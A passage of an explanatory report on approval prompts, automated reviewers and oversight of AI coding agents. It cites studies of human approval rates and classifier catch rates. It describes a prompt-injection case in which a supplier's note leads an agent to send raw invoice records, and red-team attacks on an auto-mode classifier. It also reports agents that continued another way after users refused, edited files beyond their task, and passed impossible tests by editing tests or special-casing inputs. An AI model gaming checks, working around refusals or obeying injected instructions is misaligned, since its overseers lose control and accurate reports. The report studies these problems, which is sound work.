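Codex asks in the right places, but it may ask too often. Step 9 could produce 400 prompts if the agent sends each email with a separate call and the engineer hasn't approved that kind of action for the whole session. Turning on Auto-review would remove those prompts, along with the one about the migration.

The sandbox also helps if a leftover setting points the rehearsal at the live table. Step 5 would then need the network, so Codex would ask for permission when the engineer expected no prompt. Claude Code's classifier might receive only the command, which would look the same whichever database the setting named. An engineer could get similar protection in either product by giving the agent a password that works only for the copy and having a separate release system run the approved migration.

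Neither product's permission system examines step 10, so the engineer would still need a completion gate.

### What users can see and change

Rules and modes help only if users can tell which ones apply. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The commercial agents often made users choose between constant prompts and an automated reviewer that they could barely see or control.

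In the Claude chatbot, the researchers set a tool to "Needs approval" and asked for an email draft. Claude created the draft without asking, and the browser's log showed the call marked as needing no approval. A draft does little harm, so skipping the prompt may have been sensible, but the "Needs approval" label was wrong. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked". Codex did better because its automated reviewer was a visible setting, off by default. But users could turn it on only for all tools at once, so they couldn't, for example, let it handle web requests and review database changes themselves.

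Many of the research proposals were meant to reduce the user's work or make enforcement firmer, but Michael and Roesner found none that fully combined low user effort, precisely defined rules and enforcement that doesn't depend on a model. Only six clearly allowed users to change or withdraw a permission later, while most of the commercial agents did.

### How practitioners decide

People who work with agents seem to judge requests much as asymmetric friction would suggest. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other requests, and 82.2% were more willing to grant a request when the agent worked in an isolated environment. 69.2% were less willing to let an agent delete files, and 56.1% would never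 give it full administrator rights.

Sensitive data was also off limits for 61.7% of them, and email and other personal information for 58.9%. A simple division between reading and writing would miss these limits. In the billing task, many of them might object more to step 2, which reads customer records, than to step 4, which changes code.

Interviewees cared whether they could undo an action, and some relied on backups or version control to recover from mistakes. Salerno and colleagues therefore recommend that prompts show whether and how users can undo an action, with stronger warnings or a second confirmation when they can't.

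It was also unclear how much a refusal ruled out. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether this respected the refusals. Anthropic and OpenAI both want their agents to find another way after a block, which makes sense if the person objected to one command but less sense if they objected to the goal. If the database administrator refuses a script that deletes the old columns, the agent shouldn't try to empty them instead. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting people choose between refusing an action and ruling out the whole approach.

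Agents can also go beyond their task without breaking a rule. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and it changed others too. More than half of the survey respondents wanted finer control over what agents can access, and a similar share wanted a lasting record of what the agents had done.

Even among volunteers, who may care more than most people about permissions, only 47.7% said they read requests carefully, while 20.6% said they approved them by default and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported. Salerno and colleagues warn that products should not treat repeated approval as a preference, since it may only reflect fatigue or a deadline.

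Writing the rules in advance doesn't necessarily help, as *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found in a study of 113 people who supervised a simulated day of agent work. According to Salerno and colleagues, the participants' rules blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the review to a model. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent was working. When prompted, they approved most of the overreaching actions.

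## When does approval become rubber-stamping?

A high approval rate doesn't establish that people are rubber-stamping an agent's requests, just as it doesn't for change-advisory boards. If 1% of the requests are harmful, a reviewer who never makes a mistake still approves 99% of them. Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, and says a rate that high suggests many of them are clicking by reflex. That may be true, but they could also be reviewing carefully and seeing few harmful requests.

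### What an approval rate leaves out

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, 100 of which would do harm, and a reviewer approves 97% of them. The 300 refusals might include all 100 harmful requests, plus 200 harmless ones that the reviewer wanted done differently, or they might include no harmful requests. So a reviewer with a 97% approval rate could be catching anywhere from 0% to 100% of harmful requests. We could tell from the approval rate that something harmful got through only if more than 3% of requests were harmful, because there would then be more harmful requests than refusals.

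Counting an automated reviewer's blocks has the same problem. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of Claude Code sessions include a block by auto mode's classifier. Anthropic calls this evidence that the classifier is doing real work. The blocks could also be false alarms, because the figure doesn't show how many of the blocked actions were harmful.

Measuring a reviewer's catch rate requires knowing in advance which requests are harmful. The simplest way is to plant harmful requests among ordinary ones and count how many the reviewer refuses.

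### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic ran this test in a study published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and had them work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

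The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also counted how often the two disagreed, which is enough to calculate the rest of the table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

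The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures seem to come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the command appeared. If it didn't, the late group may contain more people who click quickly, and part of the drop would be due to that difference rather than fatigue.

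The testers' performance at the start of a session matters more than the later drop. Even then, they approved about 83% of commands that Anthropic considered clearly dangerous, and fatigue can't explain most of that. Some testers may not have understood the command, or may have assumed that the agent had a reason for it or that nothing in a test environment could matter.

The main objection to the experiment is that the testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command wiped the project. Research on browser warnings gives a reason to take this objection seriously. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes an earlier laboratory study in which 57 people saw a security warning while logging in to a bank's website. Of those using their own passwords, 36% continued past the warning, compared with 53% of all participants, some of whom were playing a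 role with a fake password. In another laboratory study, 46% of participants said they had ignored a warning because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task.

Developers working on their own projects probably catch more than the testers' 13.6%. If they caught three times as many, that would be about 41%, still less than half the classifier's rate. But some differences would lower their rate. A developer at work has no evaluator watching and often has something else to do while the agent runs. Real mistakes, such as a leftover setting that points a migration script at the live table, can also be harder to spot than a clearly dangerous command.

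The experiment also has no count of false alarms. A reviewer who refuses everything would catch every dangerous command, so the 89% catch rate is hard to interpret without the refusal rate for harmless commands from the same sessions. The classifier probably wasn't refusing everything, since its false-alarm rate was low in Anthropic's earlier tests. The comparison is good evidence that people miss most obvious dangers in routine prompts, but weaker evidence of how large the gap would be for a careful engineer working on a live database.

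### Why people reject plans more often

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. This doesn't necessarily mean that people examine plans properly and approve permission requests with little scrutiny.

Part of the gap could arise, though, because a plan bundles many steps and a user may reject the whole plan over one of them. If a user objected to 3% of steps, each independently of the others, a 16-step plan would contain at least one objectionable step 39% of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁶), with no change in how strictly the user judged each step.

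Anthropic doesn't report why users rejected the plans, and many of the reasons probably had nothing to do with safety. An engineer might reject the billing agent's plan because it uses an unfamiliar library, forgets the French-language version of the email or schedules the mailing for a Friday night. Rejecting a plan also disrupts little because the agent hasn't done any work yet, whereas refusing a command halfway through a task can prevent the agent from finishing.

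The 39% shows that people read plans closely enough to disagree with them, while a 3% refusal rate shows less about how closely they read prompts. But someone who objects to the choice of library may still overlook the line about deleting three columns. To find out whether plan review catches harm, researchers would have to plant a harmful step in some plans, as Anthropic did with single commands.

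### Showing what an action adds up to

Some harmful requests look harmless however carefully a person reads the approval prompt. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice records into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved, the tool is allowed and the file name is ordinary, so the action is a violation only because of the file's history.

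The proposed solution, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, quotes the user's original restriction, shows the exact action and states the combined effect in a sentence. In the example, the prompt states that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that the action would send it to the auditor. The prompt leaves the reviewer to decide whether this is a violation, and the reviewer can open the recorded events behind the statement.

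Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Every participant judged 12 requests, half of them malicious, for 960 decisions in total. Participants also rated their own workload on a standard questionnaire, where a higher score means the task was more demanding.

| Prompt | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
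| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| The action's exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| The original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. Organising those facts seems to have helped further, but the study was too small to be sure. After statistical adjustment, the ledger reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The evidence that the ledger saved time, about five seconds, is slightly stronger because that interval just excludes zero. The ledger showed no advantage when a violation depended on a chain of several steps, as reviewers approved 7 of 30 of these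 harmful requests with the ledger and the same number with the log.

Better evidence also made people refuse more harmless requests. This did little harm in the study because half the requests were malicious. If the same rates held for 10,000 requests of which 1% were harmful, moving from the short description to the ledger would catch about 31 more harmful requests, refuse about 580 more harmless ones, and add roughly 47 hours of reading. That is worthwhile if each catch saves a customer database but not if it saves a scratch file, so the ledger is best kept for the few prompts where a wrong approval could do serious damage.

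Even those figures are probably too favourable. The participants were unpaid volunteers who knew that their whole task was to judge requests, and about half the requests they saw were malicious. With the shortest prompt they still caught 45% of the malicious requests, more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers, who met one dangerous command in a session full of ordinary ones. The two studies differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to any single cause, but a good deal of research has examined how people's attention changes when danger is rare.

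### Familiar warnings

People stop reading messages that look like ones they have seen before. Böhme and Köpsell's *Trained to accept?* (2010) tested this on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool by varying the wording and layout of a consent request. People accepted the request more readily the more it resembled a software licence agreement, apparently because they had learned from years of such agreements that only clicking "accept" was useful. An approval prompt that looks like the previous fifty invites people to accept it in the same way.

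However, people don't ignore every warning. Akhawe and Felt recorded more than 25 million security warnings shown by the Firefox and Chrome browsers in 2013. Users continued past 7% to 23% of warnings that a site might contain malicious software or be a scam, depending on the browser and type of warning. But they continued past 70% of Chrome's warnings that it couldn't verify a site's identity.

One likely reason is that the two kinds of warning differ in accuracy. Nearly all the warnings about malicious sites were correct, while identity warnings often appear because a harmless website is badly set up. Among identity warnings, Chrome users dismissed the most common type 82% of the time and expired-certificate warnings 57% of the time. They also dismissed the common type faster, typically in 1.7 seconds rather than 2.7. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as warning fatigue. The common type may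 also have been more harmless, in which case some of the dismissals were sensible.

By this standard, a typical approval prompt is worse than Chrome's identity warning because it appears many times a day and is almost always about something safe. Agent users may also be more likely to ignore warnings. Linux users, whom the researchers took to be more technically skilled, ignored Firefox's malware warnings 18% of the time, compared with 7% for Windows users, although the pattern was reversed in Chrome.

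The browser data also cast doubt on two popular fixes, requiring more clicks and linking to further details. Chrome users dismissed warnings about dangerous sites more often than Firefox users did, even though dismissing them took two clicks in Chrome and one in Firefox. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make one decision and then click as many times as it takes. Users opened Chrome's explanation of an identity warning only 1.6% of the time, so if the age of the last backup matters to the database administrator's decision, it has to be in the prompt itself.

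### Rare dangers

People tend to miss rare things even when they are trying hard to find them. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searched cluttered images somewhat like those at an airport security check. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, as Fleck and Mitroff (2007) report in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

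*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research on searches where targets were rare. Searchers mostly came to need more evidence before reporting a target, rather than becoming worse at seeing it. Professional radiologists and airport screeners showed much the same pattern as novices. In several of the experiments, telling people whether each answer was right made the bias stronger, because nearly every message confirmed that there was no target. Someone who approves 50 commands and sees nothing go wrong is getting similar feedback.

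Drifting attention may also play a part. After a search experiment with 60 people, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*).

Fleck and Mitroff found that people sometimes miss a target they have noticed, because they press the usual key before they can stop themselves. They had 20 people search for tools among pictures of other objects, and let half of them correct their previous answer by pressing a key. When 2% of the pictures contained a tool, people without this option missed 31% of the tools, and people with it missed 10%. But *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* (Miyazaki, 2015) cites later work in which the option made only a marginal difference when the search was hard.

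These experiments involved looking at pictures, whereas a permission prompt is a line or two of text about a command. They suggest what might go wrong with approvals, but they don't show how often it does. They also suggest a simple test for agent products: hold an approved irreversible action for ten seconds with a "cancel" button on the screen. The delay would help someone who approved too fast, but not someone who didn't understand the command.

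### Trusting a system that is usually right

Because agents are competent most of the time, the people approving their work can develop automation bias, which is the tendency to follow an automated aid even when other evidence shows that it is wrong, or to overlook a problem because the aid didn't mention it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the research and found this bias in experts as well as beginners and in teams as well as individuals. It concluded that training and instructions can't prevent the bias. A related problem is complacency, where people don't sufficiently check a system that seems to work. It appears when other tasks compete for their attention.

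That describes the normal use of a coding agent fairly well. The engineer starts the billing task, turns to something else, and is interrupted by an approval prompt. Telling the engineer to be more careful is unlikely to help much, and adding a second approver may help less than hoped, since both will have the same reasons to trust the agent.

Familiarity, rarity and trust would each produce a decline like the one among Anthropic's testers, and that experiment can't separate them. The remedy depends on the cause, because a prompt with a new layout might help against familiarity but would do nothing about trust.

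### Whether a required check keeps working

Surgeons have tried a required check on a far larger scale with the World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist, which has the operating team pause at set moments to confirm such things as the patient's identity and the planned procedure. Haynes and colleagues reported in 2009 that deaths and complications fell after hospitals in eight cities introduced it. In 2014, Urbach and colleagues studied its adoption across Ontario and found no significant fall in either. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports that the Ontario study covered 109,341 patients before the checklist and 106,360 after. With that many patients, the study is unlikely to have missed a large benefit.

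Later evidence is just as mixed. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist* reviewed 25 studies and found that the checklist did not consistently reduce complications. In one of those studies, from the United States, surgical site infections barely changed overall, from 3.13% to 2.96%, but in bowel surgery, which had by far the highest rate, they fell from 24.1% to 11.5%. A checklist may help most where the risk is highest, but the study compared seven specialties, and with seven comparisons there is about a 30% chance that at least one will look significant by luck.

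Nearly all this research compares outcomes before and after the checklist was adopted, so it can't fully separate the checklist's effect from the effects of other changes. Part of the early success may have come from the training and enthusiasm that accompanied the checklist. Hospitals that were later required to adopt it could tick every box without having the conversation it was meant to prompt.

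A company that requires approval for every live migration runs the same risk. Its records can show that an administrator approved all 40 migrations last year without showing whether anyone looked at the scripts. If the company judges the rule by the number of approvals on file, staff will produce approvals whether or not they review the scripts.

### What might help

Removing prompts about safe actions spares people's attention and makes harmful prompts a larger share of those that remain. If 1 prompt in 100 is harmful and the harness stops showing 95 of the 99 harmless ones, 1 in 5 of the remaining prompts will be harmful. Akhawe and Felt likewise advise designers to estimate how often a warning will appear before adding it. However, Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of harmful prompts early in a session, before most of the fatigue set in. Showing fewer prompts may not raise the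 catch rate much above that unless the remaining ones are also easier to judge.

**Better evidence.** In the Consent Ledger study, the catch rate rose from 45% to 76% as the prompts improved, the largest gain in these experiments that a designer could copy directly. The danger is that people will come to trust the summary as they trust the agent. Hossain and colleagues warn that a wrong but confident statement could cause the bias it is supposed to counter. They haven't yet tested whether reviewers notice such statements, because they showed participants only correct ones. When they tested the software that would have to produce the statements, it flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and lacked the evidence to decide on six.

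**Planted tests.** Many countries require airports to use a system that inserts a fake gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, then tells the screener it was a test. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that planted targets also help people find real ones. They asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, and a tenth of the ordinary screens contained a T. When the researchers added 50 test screens to 250 ordinary ones, the students found more of the real Ts, with no noticeable increase in false alarms.

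In later experiments the benefit depended on the planted targets resembling the real ones, and people got little help in finding a letter that was never planted. A developer who keeps meeting planted file deletions may get better at spotting deletions but not at noticing that report.csv contains customer records. The tests also made up one screen in six, and few developers would put up with that many fake prompts.

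Other evidence is less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies tried earlier, including forcing people to answer more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, but they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planted cases did no better than having two people read each scan.

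Planted tests are more clearly useful for measurement. If a company plants 20 harmful requests and its staff refuse 3, the catch rate is probably between 3% and 38%. That range is wide, but it is enough to show that the company shouldn't rely on its approval prompts to protect a live database. The harness must not carry out a planted request that staff approve. Anthropic ensured this by changing only the displayed text.

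**Required reasons.** An approver could have to write why an action is safe before allowing it. None of these experiments tested that for agent prompts, and approvers would soon type "looks fine" by habit. A question that the approver can answer only by inspecting the action should work better. Before the migration, for example, the administrator might have to name the columns the script will remove, and the harness could compare the answer with what the script did to the rehearsal copy. This is slow and annoying, so it suits a handful of actions a month.

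### A model as the first reviewer

If the classifier reviewed every command first, an inattentive person reviewing afterwards would add little. The classifier caught far more dangerous commands than the testers did, and the table of disagreements shows that the testers refused only 6 of the 116 it allowed. Using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116, so both seem to struggle with some of the same commands.

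Letting a person overrule the classifier could even make things worse. The testers approved 800 of the 937 commands it blocked. They didn't know about the blocks, and would presumably have been more careful if a prompt had explained them. But a product that turns each block into an ordinary "allow or refuse" question risks losing much of the classifier's benefit.

Reviewers who have fewer decisions to make could spend much more time on each. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, which would mean a ninth as many prompts to review. Anthropic could repeat its experiment with auto mode on to test whether people do spend more time on each prompt.

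The 89% also applies only to plainly dangerous commands. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test of an earlier version of auto mode on 128 ambiguous tasks, such as cleaning up old files or cancelling jobs. Auto mode let through 81% of the risky actions. Many of these were edits to files inside the project, which the classifier never reviews, so the 81% reflects gaps in the system's coverage as much as errors in the classifier's judgement.

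Anthropic separately commissioned tests using deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a safety company, built attacks designed to slip past the classifier. The share that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it, measured partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that the agent would read, and none of 720 attempts succeeded with auto mode on. That is weaker evidence for the reviewer than it seems, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the same models without a reviewer.

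The first reviewer can be ordinary software instead of a language model. The software behind the Consent Ledger tracks which files came from which and checks each action against the user's stated limits. When Hossain and colleagues let it block actions by itself, one agent did harm in 6 of 120 malicious runs, down from 52. The agent completed 100 of 120 harmless runs, down from 104. Both agents in this test used small, old models, and the software needs a complete record of what the agent has done. When part of the record was missing, the share of harmless runs that finished dropped to 77%. Where the record is complete, people can review only the cases that the software marks as undecided.

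### Who answers for an approval

A classifier can stop a bad migration, but a person has to be responsible for one that goes ahead. If it deletes customers' billing history, somebody has to explain the decision to them and pay for the damage. Somebody also needs the authority to accept the risk beforehand. A model can estimate that a migration will cause two hours of downtime, but whether that is acceptable is a business judgement that the model has no standing to make for the company.

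People also know things that nobody has written down. The support manager may know that a large customer is threatening to leave and shouldn't get an automated apology. An engineer may remember that the finance team still uses one of the old columns each March. A reviewer that sees only the request and the command can't be expected to know these things.

Accountability doesn't require a person to answer every prompt, and making someone do so can weaken it. An administrator who clicks through 50 requests a day will get the blame for the one that goes wrong without having had a fair chance to stop it. For the billing task, the company could hold its engineering manager responsible for what the classifier may allow and for checking a sample of its decisions. The database administrator would then be responsible only for the migration. The screen would show the columns, the number of records and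 the age of the last tested backup, and the administrator would have enough time to read them.

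## What does friction cost, and how do people and agents get around it?

Answering an approval request takes a person seconds, but the interruption may also make them lose track of other work. Finished changes wait in a queue, and teams save changes up so that they need fewer approvals. When these interruptions and delays grow, people loosen the rules, and agents sometimes satisfy a check without doing the work it was meant to confirm.

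### What an interruption costs

The approval rule set the cost of a prompt, c, at $1, based on one minute of attention at $60 an hour. That is reasonable for someone who is already watching the agent. If the prompt interrupts an engineer who is concentrating on something else, and they lose ten minutes, c rises to $10, which is more than the $8.50 the migration prompt is worth.

Ten minutes to get back to work after an interruption is plausible, but the best data concern longer breaks. In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, Parnin and Rugaber analysed 10,000 recorded sessions by 85 programmers, counting a new session after at least 15 minutes without activity. Programmers made their first edit within a minute in only 10% of sessions, and in about 30% they took more than half an hour. Some of that time went on reading or debugging that the work needed anyway. When they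 returned to the piece of code they had last edited, they made an edit within a minute 35% of the time, so a brief prompt that leaves the code on the screen probably delays them much less than a lunch break does.

How much friction disrupts people also depends on the work they are doing. In *Breaking the Flow*, Ma, Huang and Leach interrupted 20 students with pop-ups and visitors while they wrote, interpreted and reviewed code. On-screen messages from someone in authority significantly lengthened the time students needed to understand code. Approval prompts also appear on screen, but the study is too small to estimate their effect.

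People also interrupt themselves while an agent works, so removing prompts doesn't remove all interruptions. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who used agents daily. Ten often watched the agent, which felt like wasted time. Eleven switched to other work, and seven turned to their phones or social media. Participants found it hard to plan around a wait because they couldn't tell when the agent would finish.

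Switching tasks by choice may be more disruptive than being interrupted by something external. *Task Interruption in Software Development Projects* (Shakeri Hossein Abad, Karras and colleagues, 2018) found this in 4,910 task records from 17 developers, although most of the 132 developers surveyed believed the opposite. The study measured disruption by how long a task stayed suspended and how many further interruptions occurred during that time. People may choose to leave tasks that can wait, which would make voluntary switches look more disruptive than they are.

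When nobody sees a prompt, the agent sits idle until someone does. *ParallelPilot* (2026) lists missed requests for input among the problems of developers who run several agents at once. Giving the blocked agent another job has drawbacks too. In *Switch-SWE* (2026), all seven agent configurations completed fewer tasks, at higher cost, when they had to leave a task unfinished and come back to it. A few stops at times people can plan for are therefore better. The database administrator can keep 3 p.m. free to review a migration, but can't plan around a request that might come at any time between one and five.

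### Where agent-written changes wait

When agents write more code, the delay moves to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked them to double their merged pull requests with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, pull request volume grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

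| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | About 19% | About 84% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | About 39% | About 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |

Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from a person's first review to the merge, after adjustment for author, month and size. The company kept up mainly by bypassing human reviewers. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, so much of the skipped review may have had little value. But that measure misses unnoticed defects and code that is hard to maintain.

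Waiting times vary widely. In *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), 57.7% of merged agent pull requests were accepted within six minutes, while those that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. Some of the fast merges may have come from people who had already watched the agent write the code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' changes meant to make software run faster. The median wait was 1.2 hours for changes that developers merged and 24.3 hours for those they rejected, and 26% of rejections took over a week. Some of those rejections were automatic closures after nobody had responded. Requiring a person to review every change would add the most delay to changes that are now merged within minutes.

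### Do fewer prompts mean more output?

Anthropic reports that people on its Team and Enterprise plans who adopt auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, told Anthropic about an agent that ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. With manual approval, it would have stopped at its first permission prompt and waited until morning. If this is typical, most of the gain comes from hours when nobody has to be present, and little from saved clicks.

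However, Anthropic doesn't explain how it made the comparison, and the 25% gap could come entirely from differences between people who adopt such a feature and people who don't. Someone who runs agents all day has the most prompts to avoid and would ship more in any mode. At the company that He and colleagues studied, early adopters of AI tools were already nearly two standard deviations more productive than other developers before adopting them. The researchers therefore compared each developer with their own past, but their estimates of the gain from adopting AI still ranged from about 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method.

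Some adopters had also been skipping all permission checks. For them, auto mode adds checks, so any rise in output must have another cause. A count of pull requests also doesn't measure the changes' value.

### Why costly approvals make batches bigger

If each approval is expensive, a team can save money by asking for fewer of them and putting more changes into each. Suppose a team finishes D changes a day, each approval costs K however many changes it covers, and each finished change costs h for every day it waits. If the team submits Q changes at a time, it needs D/Q approvals a day, which cost KD/Q. The pile grows steadily from zero to Q before each approval, so on average Q/2 changes are waiting, at a cost of hQ/2. The daily total is

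KD/Q + hQ/2

As the batch grows, the first part falls and the second rises. The total is lowest where the two are equal, at Q = √(2KD/h).

Manufacturers use the same formula to decide how much to order or produce at once. *Modelagem de um Problema de Dimensionamento de Lotes com Demanda Variavel* (2019) traces it to Ford W. Harris's 1913 article in the magazine *Factory*, and *A 1.932 Guarantee for (r,Q) Policies in Continuous-Review Lost-Sales Inventory Systems* (2026) still builds on it.

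Suppose the billing company finishes 40 changes a day, each waiting change costs $2 a day, and 1% of changes contain a fault. The table shows what happens if the company adds a meeting that raises the cost of an approval from $10 to $40.

| | K = $10 | K = $40 |
|---|---|---|
| Best batch | 20 changes | 40 changes |
| Approvals | 2 a day | 1 a day |
| Cost of approvals and waiting | $40 a day | $80 a day |
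| Chance that a batch contains a fault | 18% | 33% |
| Changes withdrawn, if the team withdraws every faulty batch | About 7 a day | About 13 a day |

The last figure, 33%, is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰. Forty changes a day at a 1% fault rate still produce an average of two faults every five days. But each fault is now harder to find among twice as many changes, and removing it delays twice as much good work. The more burdensome approval would have to catch enough extra faults to make up for that. This arithmetic is consistent with DORA's view that slow approval leads to larger releases.

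Agents enlarge batches even if nobody adds friction. If they raise output from 40 changes a day to 160 and an approval still costs $10, the best batch size is again 40. At the company He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. That fits the model but is weak evidence for it, because AI tools also make large changes easier to write.

The model makes several assumptions:

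- Changes arrive at a steady rate, and each day of waiting costs the same.
- An approver is always available and approves the whole batch at once.
- The cost of an approval doesn't depend on the size of the batch. A fixed extra cost per change would leave the best batch the same, but if 40 changes take more than twice as long to review as 20, smaller batches become better.
- The team ignores the cost of faults when it chooses a batch size. Counting that cost would also favour smaller batches, but it often falls on someone else, such as the support desk.
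- Faults are independent of one another.

The last assumption is probably the least realistic. *BulkPR-Bench* (2026) tests agents on queues of pull requests that affect one another, where a combination can pass the public tests but fail hidden safety checks. A batch of 20 changes contains 190 pairs that might conflict, and a batch of 40 contains 780. The true chance of a fault in the larger batch could therefore be well above 33%.

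If an automated check replaces the meeting and lowers K to 40 cents, the best batch shrinks to four changes, with a 4% chance of containing a fault. A company that wants friction at the commit step should therefore make most commits cheap to check and keep the costly approval for changes like the migration, which it can submit separately.

### How people get around prompts

According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command line had written a rule by June 2026 that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was rising by about one percentage point a week. Some of these rules are narrow, such as one that allows a code formatter, but Anthropic says 5% of users allow every shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python. It is unclear whether these percentages are of all active users or only of those with a rule, so between 24%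 and 48% of active users have given up most of the protection that prompts offer for shell commands.

Sixty-two percent had either used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. The 62% combines very different choices, including sensible ones like stopping Claude Code from asking about the test suite. Bypass mode can also be reasonable inside an isolated container, but Anthropic's figures don't show how many of those sessions ran in one. Even so, a security team that counts on a prompt before every risky command is probably wrong about many sessions.

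People say they get around friction mostly to save time. One engineer told Salerno and colleagues that constant clicking cancels out the time an agent is supposed to save. Another said that with three hours left to deliver, they would test and ship the code without reading it. In their survey, 40.2% let agents run with little active monitoring, though 22.4% refused blanket permission because they preferred to be asked each time. At Garner Health, a health technology firm, staff kept lists of approved commands by hand, and the system rejected commands that combined several steps.

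People who skip prompts can still oversee an agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have switched from approving actions in advance to watching the agent and stepping in. This approach suits edits in a private branch better than sending email.

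### How agents satisfy a check without doing the work

Suppose a typo in the engineer's new billing test makes it require a $15 refund where the written rules give $12. An honest agent reports the conflict. Another could make the software follow the rules for everyone except the customer in the test, who gets $15. The test would then pass even though the software is wrong.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests in coding tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions. The instructions took priority, so an agent could pass only by cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of tasks based on real software projects, but 2.9% of a set based on short programming problems. Agents cheated by editing the tests, writing exceptions for the tested inputs, or changing how the code checks whether two values are equal.

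More recent models still do this, at very different rates. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) used the short problems and found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7% of the impossible versions, compared with 2.8% for Opus 5.5 and 1.7% for Haiku 5.5. All of these passes came from code written to fit the failing test. Ghosh then added one sentence to Sonnet's instructions and repeated 60 of the tasks.

| Sentence added | Impossible tasks passed (of 60) |
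|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| "This session is recorded." | 6 |
| Do not write special cases for tests | 1 |

Sonnet passed as many of the ordinary tasks with the notices as without them, and a notice is only a sentence long, so there is little reason to leave it out. But the most effective notice named the exact shortcut Sonnet was taking, and an engineer writing a new gate may not know which shortcut to forbid.

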